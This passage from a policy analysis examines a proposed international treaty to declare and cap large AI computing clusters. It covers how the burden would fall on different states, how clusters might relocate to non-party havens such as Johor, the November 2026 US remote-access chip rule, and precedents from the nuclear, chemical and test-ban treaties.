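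Several governments have made access to AI their main demand. At the first summit of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body that China founded, the Iranian diplomat Mohammad Reza Ghaebi called for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to AI, including computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Sanctions give Iran its own reasons for wanting this. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose members include China, Russia, India and Iran, has adopted similar language. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* quotes a commitment to "uphold a balance between development and security" in international AI regulation. Neither statement is about declaring facilities, but both suggest that these governments would not welcome a treaty that only imposed restrictions.

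They may also object to joining late. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and none was African, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the relevant committee only after the text was finished. The staged path in the MIRI draft would repeat this pattern, because the United States and China would work out the inspection methods before anyone else joined.

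How much a cap would take from these states depends on whether they would otherwise catch up. Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer two explanations, apart from export controls, for the concentration of advanced chips in the United States. New chips may take time to reach distant markets, in which case the gap should narrow by itself and a cap would prevent that. Or the American lead may sustain itself. A developer in Nairobi can usually send a training job to an American data center with little loss of speed, so cloud companies have little reason to build another training hub in Kenya.

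The self-sustaining lead seems the better explanation for the poorest states, none of which has a known site above 10,000 H100e. They would probably remain far behind with or without a treaty, so they might lose little under a cap. But few governments would want to tell voters that they had given up an industry because the country was unlikely to get one.

### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India

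Aspiring hosts have much more to lose, and the date of a cap could matter as much to them as its level. A freeze in mid-2026 would have left Stargate UAE with no working capacity, while one in early 2028 would let it keep 2 million H100e if construction stays on schedule. A government that expected a freeze would therefore have good reason to build quickly and draw out the negotiations. Exempting sites already under construction would reduce the losses, but it would also encourage everyone to start building before the deadline.

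The aspiring hosts might want different kinds of cap. Suppose a treaty divided the present world total of about 20 million H100e by population. The United States would have to give up about 94 percent of its capacity, so this is not a serious prospect, but it shows how differently a cap could affect India and the Gulf states. The table uses rounded population figures.

| State | Population | Share by population (H100e) | Present or planned capacity (H100e) |
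|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.45 billion | 3.5 million | no known working site above 10,000 |
| China | 1.41 billion | 3.4 million | about 1.8 million |
| United States | 345 million | 840,000 | about 14.4 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 35 million | 85,000 | no known working site above 10,000 |
| Emirates | 11 million | 27,000 | 2 million planned at Stargate UAE |

If the treaty allocated capacity by population, India would be entitled to more than any other state, while the Emirates would get less than a fiftieth of what they plan to build at one site. The Emirates would do much better if the treaty allocated it by money already committed, or left it to the market. India could present itself as the champion of poorer countries in a negotiation over caps, but the Emirates would have trouble doing so because they want a share far out of proportion to their population.

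A duty to declare might help all three states buy chips. American officials worry that chips sold abroad will end up in China. If a host registered its chips' serial numbers and inspectors regularly checked a sample, the supplier's government could compare the register with sales records and notice when chips went missing. That would make it easier to tell an honest host from a smuggler's customer. Malaysia, an existing host, might also want this, because its customs records have raised suspicions of smuggling.

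A register would show that the chips were still in Riyadh, but not whether a Chinese company was renting them over the internet. Washington might care most about who was renting them, because Saudi Arabia has projects with both American and Chinese operators.

A state that hopes to host large clusters may also be able to earn Washington's trust without a treaty. The United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the Emirates after they supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline listed alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. If political support is enough to get chips, the Emirates gain little from a declaration that, under the MIRI draft, would also go to Beijing. The offer should appeal more to states that want American chips but have less to trade for them.

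### What middle powers could see

Schwab and colleagues use "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how others deploy, buy and regulate AI models. Declaring would be a light burden for such a state. At a threshold of 10,000 H100e, Britain would have one known site to declare, and France, Japan and South Korea would have none in the public data. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a substantial public machine, would fall below that threshold. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) report in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the machine has about 6,100 H100e, which is still more than 380 times the MIRI threshold.

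Norway already requires data center operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues. Other governments might need new laws. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty middle-power jurisdictions, including the European Union, and found that only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none requires developers to have their models evaluated. The study covers rules for models, not data centers, but it suggests that many of these governments are used to asking AI companies for information rather than demanding it.

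In return, middle powers could learn where the United States and China keep computing capacity that does not appear in public sources. If Japan or France knew how fast those sites were growing, it would have better warning of new AI capabilities and could prepare its defences.

But this assumes that middle powers would be allowed to read the register. The MIRI draft guarantees full access only to the United States and China, so a middle power could end up disclosing its clusters to them without seeing theirs. Its first request should probably be access to the register.

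Knowing more would not give a middle power control over an American site. Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that considers control over its own AI development strategically necessary. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how companies use AI models in those powers' own countries. His argument is strong against the idea that European or Asian laws could force American companies to open their data centers, but weaker against a treaty that the United States had chosen to join.

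### Chip equipment and memory as leverage

Middle powers have more influence over the supply of chips than over their use. A coalition that included the Netherlands and South Korea could threaten to withhold ASML's lithography machines and Korean high-bandwidth memory unless the United States and China declared their sites. The proposed Secure Chips Agreement would instead put the same kind of pressure on unregulated havens.

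Withholding supplies would not affect the 20 million H100e already in the world, but it could soon slow growth in capacity. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of the capacity in a year's time will be new. An embargo on high-bandwidth memory could slow production of the AI chips that use it once stocks ran out. An embargo on lithography machines would take longer to work, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they had for as long as they could maintain them.

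The threat would be hard to carry out. Micron, the only maker of high-bandwidth memory outside South Korea, is American, so the United States would keep some supply. South Korea and the Netherlands both depend on American military protection, and their companies would lose a great deal of money. The EU has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. Through the EU, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, is therefore part of a coalition led by the United States, one of the governments it would have to pressure.

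More plausibly, the Netherlands could ask only for access to the American register, in return for the cooperation Washington needs to keep advanced lithography machines out of China. It would have nothing similar to offer Beijing, except perhaps looser controls on those machines, which Washington would oppose.

Other proposals for cooperation among middle powers depend less on threats. Schwab and colleagues think these states cannot write binding treaties for frontier developers on their own, but could build the practical systems that support such treaties. For a facility treaty, that could mean training inspectors and running the laboratories that test monitoring devices. China might well object to British or South Korean inspectors because both countries are American allies. Schwab and colleagues also cite Chatham House, a British think tank, which is less hopeful and expects meaningful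 global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. Chatham House says one obstacle is that private companies hold the data on what their models can do. A register of sites would give governments some information of their own, but not data on what the models can do.

### China's cooperation organisation

China has been courting governments that feel left out. On July 26, 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* interprets the plan as an attempt to offset Western rule-making by offering the Global South training, research partnerships and open models.

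Within a year, the idea became a formal agreement. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31. China's foreign ministry later counted 38 founding states and said China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

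WAICO is still being set up. As of August it had not settled its leadership, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), but it has since held its first summit, in Beijing. Russia's government accepted the agreement in November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives November 26 as the agreement's effective date, but the same article also gives that date for the Russian decree, so it is unclear whether WAICO itself is in force.

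Xi called the creation of WAICO a move to "answer the call of the Global South", as quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave it some legitimacy by attending the signing, and told the conference the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Yet China Economic Review describes WAICO as a way to shape the rules outside the UN system, which is hard to reconcile with China's insistence that the UN should be the main channel. In its account of the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's foreign ministry says the organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

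WAICO has had limited appeal to richer states. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the first 29 members, but argues that, even without formal authority, WAICO could influence how the world uses AI. Zerkalo.az reports that China has also invited the European Commission to join.

So far China has offered more help with skills than with computing capacity. Xi promised developing countries a total of 5,000 training places over five years. He also offered to work on AI with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). China is short of advanced chips itself and probably has few to give away. Of the members named in these reports, only China and Indonesia have a known working site above 10,000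 H100e.

WAICO's stated aims are to help its members build AI capacity and to shape rules and technical standards, which is very different from inspecting data centers. But its members could matter in a treaty negotiation, especially if each state had one vote. They could help China press for better access to technology as a condition of any agreement.

They could also limit what China can sign. In October 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said every country had a right to the basic capacities needed to develop AI independently, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*. A duty to declare large sites is compatible with that promise, but the MIRI draft's worldwide ban on large training runs would be very hard to reconcile with it. If China signed the ban, it would have to explain its change of position to 37 partners.

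### Whether the burden is fair

States without clusters can complain that a treaty drafted by the leaders in AI would give their lead legal force. Critics of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have made a similar complaint for decades. Supporters of a facility treaty can answer that its obligations depend on the risk a facility poses. Colossus 2 needs inspectors because someone could train a dangerous model there, which isn't possible in a ministry's server room. It is also hard to call the inspections unfair to states with no sites above the threshold. At 100 megawatts, the United States would have to open at least 37 sites, while nearly every other state would open none.

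This answer works well for a register with a high threshold, but less well if the treaty places the duty on the host state. Indonesia would have to declare the Batam site and admit inspectors, although Oracle probably owns the chips and decides who uses them. Placing the duty on the owner would match it more closely to the risk, but would also reduce Indonesia's say over a site in its own territory.

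A government without clusters could reply that the owners of the clusters also collect the gains, and that a country does not benefit from avoiding inspection only because it has nothing to inspect. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and they bought it because they expect it to make money. A cap would make the imbalance worse, since the United States could keep earning from 14.4 million H100e while a state with no chips stayed at zero.

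That is a good argument against a cap without compensation, but a weak one against declarations. The gains would be just as unequal without a register, and poorer states would know less about the risks they faced. Much of the disagreement over a cap is about how dangerous advanced AI is. A government that expected a catastrophe could sensibly accept having no large clusters for many years if the leading states stopped too, while one that saw AI mainly as a source of growth would want a share of that growth before it signed.

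## Whether clusters would move to states outside the treaty

Instead of bargaining for a share of AI's growth inside a treaty, a government could stay out and invite cluster owners to build on its territory. If many owners accepted, a treaty among today's host states would cover less of the world's capacity each year, and its members would have to recruit nearly every state with spare electricity. A small membership might be enough if few owners accepted.

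### Building the next cluster somewhere else

An owner that wanted to leave could do so without moving any chips, by building its next site in a state outside the treaty and running the old one until its chips were obsolete. At the recent rate of growth, the chips working today will make up only about 9 percent of world capacity in two years.

Construction is fast enough for clusters to move to states outside the treaty. The largest sites take under two years to build, though most of the known examples are American. Khazna's delayed site in Ajman should take a little over two years from announcement to the end of its first phase. One to four years seems a fair range after allowing for permits, grid connections and later phases.

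Investment also moves easily, and states compete for it. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment as a data center hub since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). DC Byte (2025), a firm that tracks data centers, expects that simpler regulations and larger tax incentives will speed up projects in the special economic zone that Malaysia shares with Singapore.

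Electricity is harder to find. TechNave's *Malaysia to double its data centre capacity by the end of 2026* puts the expected national total at 2,100 megawatts, less than a quarter of what the five largest planned American sites should need by 2028. Malaysia also intends to bill data centers for power they reserve but do not use, which suggests that its grid has little spare capacity. A country like Malaysia could host some of the next American clusters, but probably not most of them, and owners would have to spread the rest across several other non-parties.

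### How Johor grew

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, is the closest thing to a real test of whether clusters would move. Singapore paused new data center development in 2019, and within a few years Johor was one of the largest hubs in Asia. Estimates of Johor's working capacity come from DC Byte and two property consultancies, JLL (*APPD Market Report Article*, 2025) and Knight Frank, whose latest figure appears in TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens*.

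| Date | Working capacity in Johor | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 MW | JLL |
| January 2025 | nearly 400 MW | DC Byte |
| 2025, projected in August | 500 MW | JLL |
| 2026 | 1,110 MW | Knight Frank, in TechRepublic |

The firms may count differently, so the changes from row to row are not reliable growth rates. The figures also include ordinary data centers without AI chips. Still, differences in method are unlikely to explain a hundredfold rise in about five years. All of Johor's data centers together now have slightly less power than Colossus 2 alone.

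Some published totals are much larger because they include plans. Knight Frank's figure of 5.8 gigawatts for mid-2025 includes 2 gigawatts of new announcements (The Star, *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles*, 2025). DC Byte found that most of Johor's capacity at that time was only committed or at an early stage (W.Media, *Johor still dominates growth story in SIJORI*, 2025). By November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data center projects were operating (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026).

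### Why the data centers went there

Singapore imposed its pause because data centers used so much energy. It lifted the pause in 2022 but became more selective, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) explains. According to the timeline in DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025), Singapore then allowed little new capacity. Four winning applicants shared a provisional 80 megawatts, and Singapore later promised at least 300 more. By comparison, a single campus in Johor is typically 200 to 300 megawatts.

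The pause did not drive out Singapore's existing data centers. DC Byte counted 1,072 megawatts operating there in January 2025, and Knight Frank now puts the figure at 1,118. The capacity that went across the strait was mostly new. A treaty could lose coverage in the same way if every declared site stayed in place but new ones were built in states outside it.

Chinese demand also played a part. From October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers, describes demand falling in China and rising in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, opened a facility in Johor. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted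 firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at another Johor site. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of one of the alleged smuggling schemes.

It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. DC Byte (2024) credits spillover from Singapore's pause, while Knight Frank's *Malaysia Data Centre Research Report 2023* (2023) names the pause alongside demand for cloud computing and government support. Both are judgements by people who know the market rather than measurements of cause. The timing is also inconclusive. Johor had only 10 megawatts two years after the pause began, perhaps because buying land and building take time, but the later boom also coincided with the American chip restrictions and the worldwide rush into AI.

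Thailand and Indonesia could also import American chips without a licence until November 2026, so Chinese companies could have rented them in Bangkok or Jakarta. Yet TechRepublic's figures show more than a fifth of data center capacity vacant in each city, against 0.7 percent in Johor, which suggests that being next to Singapore mattered. The pause probably explains much of why the growth happened in Johor, and AI and Chinese demand help explain its size.

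The Chinese customers are a more worrying precedent for a treaty than Singapore's companies, which moved a short distance to a place with cheap land. The Chinese customers were getting around US restrictions, and the United States took four years after first imposing them to close the loophole.

### The American rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 16, 2026. It took effect three days later, although the public can comment until January 19, 2027.

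The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the site will supply a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The same restriction applies to companies from Macau and from other states under an American arms embargo.

"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at 8 bits, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Those chips would draw about half a megawatt, far too little to detect by satellite. Linked data centers count together, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so dividing the work among several sites does not avoid the limit.

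Chips already abroad can also come under the rule. If a foreign data center later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, it needs an American licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, which could matter a good deal to ByteDance.

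Sending advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now also requires a licence, even if no Chinese customer is involved, because the Commerce Department thinks chips are more likely to be diverted there. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files monthly reports naming the parties, the destination, and the type and quantity of chips. According to Holland & Knight, the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for preapproved parties.

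The Commerce Department says it will also watch for host governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. But the rule abolishes the Data Center Validated End User programme, whose inventory logs a treaty's inspectors might have used.

China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed and promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

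Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, took a different position, telling journalists, "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Four days before the rule came out, he had announced that Malaysia would legally require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He has since limited the chip requirement to chips under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The government expects to bring a data center bill to parliament in 2027.

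The state that looked most like a haven is preparing a small facility declaration of its own, apparently to keep its supply of chips. This is an encouraging sign that a small treaty could work, but it may mean less in practice because Johari's ministry does not yet have details of the data centers' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times pointed out that companies that only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

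### Which owners could still leave

Export licences give the United States strong leverage over any new host, because most of the world's leading AI chips rely on American technology. The November rule shows that Washington can use this leverage on states that have signed no agreement. But the rule targets Chinese customers and would do little to stop the companies that have the most clusters from moving them. Google or Microsoft could still build in Malaysia without a licence as long as the seller filed its monthly reports.

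For these companies, a rule based on who owns a cluster would work better. If the United States required American companies to declare their clusters in any country, they could not avoid declaring them by building abroad. To avoid the rule, they would have to sell the chips or move the parent company out of the United States, and a parent based elsewhere would lose its exemption in the five listed countries. Trump has recently commented on possible limits on American companies' data centers abroad, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear what policy might follow.

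Foreign owners with no Chinese customers, such as Nscale or Nebius, could still import American chips into many countries without a licence. An owner-based treaty would cover Nscale only if Britain joined, and Nebius only if the Netherlands did. The Commerce Department can add countries to its list of destinations that require a licence, so it could close a particular haven fairly quickly once it noticed the problem.

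This system does not cover Huawei's chips. China probably has few to spare now, but within several years it might supply a non-party with enough for a large cluster. If China joined the treaty, it could block such sales itself. If it stayed out, it would be by far the largest non-party, with its own chip industry and clusters, and that would be a much bigger concern than American clusters moving to Johor.

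American policy has also been unsteady. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. An owner who disliked a treaty might start building in a non-party state and hope that American rules loosened before the site was ready. But the rules could also prove stricter than the owner expected. The Commerce Department now claims that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies could already have broken an existing rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that position contestable. In the department's view, investors who thought they had found a legal gap in Johor may have been breaking the law. Lenders will presumably consider that risk before financing a site in another country that seems to offer such a gap.

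### Carbon leakage as a comparison

Economists have studied a similar problem, carbon leakage, in heavy industry. When some countries limit greenhouse gas emissions, factories may move to countries that do not, or lose business to competitors there.

*Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, raised the carbon contained in committed countries' imports from uncommitted countries by about 8 percent. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that clean air laws led the American multinationals they affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent, but the most heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries.

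By contrast, *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market had shifted emissions out of Europe. The study followed 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of them subject to the market. Carbon was cheap for much of that period, and the EU gave many exposed industries free allowances, so the companies had little reason to leave.

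These results suggest that modest rules cause modest relocation, but clusters might be more mobile than factories. A steelmaker that moves abroad has to ship its steel back to its customers, whereas a developer can send a finished AI model anywhere over a network. AI capacity also grows much faster than steel capacity, so owners choose sites for new facilities far more often. On the other hand, a government can cut off a cluster's supply of chips by refusing a licence, while a steelmaker can buy coal from many countries.

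Leakage also matters more for AI than for climate policy, because a small amount could defeat a ban on training. If rising emissions abroad offset 5 percent of a country's cuts, the other 95 percent still helps the climate. But 1 percent of American AI capacity is about 144,000 H100e, enough to complete a training run of 10^27 operations in under three months if the chips worked as one cluster.

### What an owner would save by moving

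A duty to declare costs an owner much less than a cap, so owners should have less reason to move. Google's Omaha site, for example, has a capital cost of about $9 billion. Spread over five years, that is $150 million a month, whether or not the site is running. If paperwork, inspectors' visits and staff to escort the inspectors cost $5 million a year, a one-month delay in opening would cost as much as 30 years of declarations. Moving the project abroad to avoid declaring it would therefore not be worthwhile if the move delayed the opening by even a month.

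A freeze would create a stronger reason to move, because Google would lose the growth expected at Omaha by 2028, nearly 700,000 H100e. A company would accept considerable delay and legal risk to keep that growth.

The calculation for declarations leaves out secrecy, which matters much more to some owners than to others. Google's Omaha site already appears in permits and satellite images, so declaring it would reveal relatively little, whereas a company with smuggled chips or a secret military customer would reveal a lot. The few owners who moved to avoid declaring might therefore be the ones other governments most wanted to know about, in which case a low overall rate of relocation would be misleading. Treaty members could still find the larger sites by satellite, but they would have no right to go in and see which chips were there.

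## How earlier treaties dealt with unequal burdens

Governments have negotiated treaties that burdened some states more than others on reactors, chemical plants, nuclear tests, refrigerants and battleships. The treaties on reactors, chemical plants and refrigerants now cover nearly every state. The nuclear test ban still has not entered into force thirty years after it opened for signature, and the limits on battleships lasted less than fifteen years.

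### Inspecting the states without the bomb

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons, while every other party promises not to acquire any. Only those other parties have to accept inspections by the IAEA, which checks that nobody diverts material from civil reactors and fuel plants. States with more plants get more inspections, so the burden fell mainly on those with large civil nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, such as West Germany, Japan and Canada.

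West Germany and Japan hoped to compete with American and British companies in the reactor business. They feared that inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take industrial secrets from their plants while their competitors' plants went uninspected. Some West Germans also resented the lower status the treaty gave their country. Konrad Adenauer, a former chancellor, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

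In December 1967, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty was still under negotiation, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later. Both countries already had nuclear weapons, so these voluntary inspections could reveal little about the weapons' spread. The offers were meant to show that American and British companies would accept the same inconvenience as companies in countries without nuclear weapons.

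The offers took a long time to become agreements. The American one took effect in December 1980, according to the IAEA's annual report for 2023. France followed in 1981, the Soviet Union in 1985 and China in 1989. Under such an agreement the state lists the facilities it is willing to open, the agency chooses which of them to inspect, and the state can later withdraw material. The agency has chosen very few, as its figures for 2023 show:

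| Type of agreement | Facilities under safeguards | Power reactors among them | Nuclear material (significant quantities) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, for states without the weapon | 688 | 248 | 191,406 |
| Limited to particular items, in India, Israel and Pakistan | 26 | 18 | 6,323 |
| Voluntary offers by the five weapon states | 10 | 1 | 38,210 |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material needed to make one bomb, about 8 kilograms for plutonium. The five weapon states' offers to accept safeguards hardly evened out the burden. These states hosted 1.4 percent of the facilities under safeguards, and only one of those was a power reactor, although the United States alone runs more than ninety. The agency did choose some important stores, and the ten facilities it safeguarded in the five states held about 90 percent of all the separated plutonium under safeguards.

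The detailed rules for inspections probably did more to win over West Germany and Japan. An IAEA committee negotiated a model agreement in 1970 and 1971, with both countries closely involved. It limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in a plant, requires the agency to protect commercial secrets, and caps inspectors' time at each site. The cap for a reactor is 50 person-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, it is 30 × √*E* person-days a year or 450, whichever is higher, where *E* is the amount of material in a unit called effective kilograms. The cap is 600 person-days for a plant with *E* = 400 and 1,200 for one with four times the material, so the formula allows more inspection at larger plants but less per kilogram.

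West Germany also kept Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear inspectorate, as an intermediary between its plants and the IAEA. Japan insisted on terms no worse than Euratom's. West Germany's safeguards agreement took effect in February 1977 and Japan's in December, nearly a decade after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The complaints delayed the system considerably, but both countries joined.

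### States with very little nuclear material

Most countries had little or no nuclear material to inspect. In 1974 the IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed safeguards procedures for such states. Its purpose was to reduce the burden while still allowing effective checks, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. By the end of 2023 nearly a hundred states had one, about half of the states with safeguards agreements.

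The original version left the IAEA with hardly any means of finding out whether a state still qualified. In 2005 its board called this a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text, but the agency could not make every state accept it. Fifteen states still had the old version at the end of 2024, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only in 2024, long after it had announced plans for nuclear power.

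The agency's latest Safeguards Statement covers 2025. That year the agency applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out nearly 3,000 checks at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to elbalad.news. It reached a conclusion for 179 of those states, and the number with the old protocol fell to 11. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives 191 states, the same number that the IAEA listed in mid-2025 as having agreements in force. The difference is probably North Korea, which still has an agreement on paper but does not admit inspectors.

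Even after decades of inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot easily rule out hidden nuclear sites. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 states. For another 63 that had accepted its strongest inspection rules, it could vouch only for the material they had declared, because it had not finished checking for undeclared activity.

All this costs surprisingly little. The IAEA spent about €143 million from its regular budget on safeguards in 2023, or about €200,000 per facility. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field that year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is an average of about ten days per facility or other location. Inspectors also rely on equipment they leave behind, and Xinhua reports nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals in 2025.

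### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to every party. All must give up chemical weapons, and any that have them must destroy them at their own expense. Russia and the United States, the leading military powers, had the largest arsenals, at about 40,000 and 28,000 tonnes, so they bore by far the heaviest disarmament duties. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both many years after the original deadline.

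The convention also covers ordinary industry, because some chemicals used in dyes, plastics and pesticides can also be used to make weapons. Parties report the relevant chemicals and facilities every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), including past activity and plans for the year ahead, as its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. The OPCW then inspects military and industrial sites around the world.

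Governments must declare plants that handle more than a set amount of a chemical, and the amount depends on how dangerous the chemical is. The threshold is 1 tonne a year for most chemicals one step away from a weapon, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. For phosgene, which industry uses in bulk, it is 30 tonnes. Routine inspections start at 10 and 200 tonnes respectively, so a plant between the two thresholds must be declared but is not normally inspected. The MIRI draft uses a single threshold, requiring both declaration and monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100e.

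Roughly 80 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have industrial sites that inspectors could visit. There are around 5,000 of these sites, many of them in countries with large chemical industries, such as China, the United States, India, Japan and Germany. In the last years before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, about one for every twenty sites. Of those inspections, 169 were at plants that made ordinary organic chemicals.

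The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents inspectors from concentrating on the country with the most plants. For sites that make phosgene and similar chemicals or ordinary organic chemicals, which together account for most sites, its Verification Annex caps each state's yearly total at three inspections plus 5 percent of its declared sites, or at 20 inspections, whichever is lower. A state with 100 sites has to accept at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20. The plants are chosen partly at random, with some weight given to spreading inspections across regions. These rules protect large producers but leave most of their plants unvisited in any year.

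The Chemical Weapons Convention also gives large producers more influence. The OPCW's Executive Council has 41 seats, 16 of which normally go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, and no state has a veto. American chemical companies supported the convention, partly because it restricts trade in some chemicals with non-parties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was to enter into force 180 days after the sixty-fifth state ratified it, whichever states those were, which put pressure on the United States to join. The US Senate approved the convention on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise miss its place on the first executive council. But Congress then passed a law that departs from the convention's text by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbidding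 inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

### A test ban that needs 44 ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions by anyone. The duty is formally equal, but it greatly constrains states that have nuclear weapons or might want them, while a country that never planned to test doesn't have to change anything.

Negotiators of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty wanted all the states that mattered to join before any of them was bound. The treaty will therefore not take effect until 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, according to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says all 44 took part in the negotiations of 1994 to 1996 and had power or research reactors at the time. These criteria brought in India, Pakistan and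 Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), without singling them out as nuclear powers.

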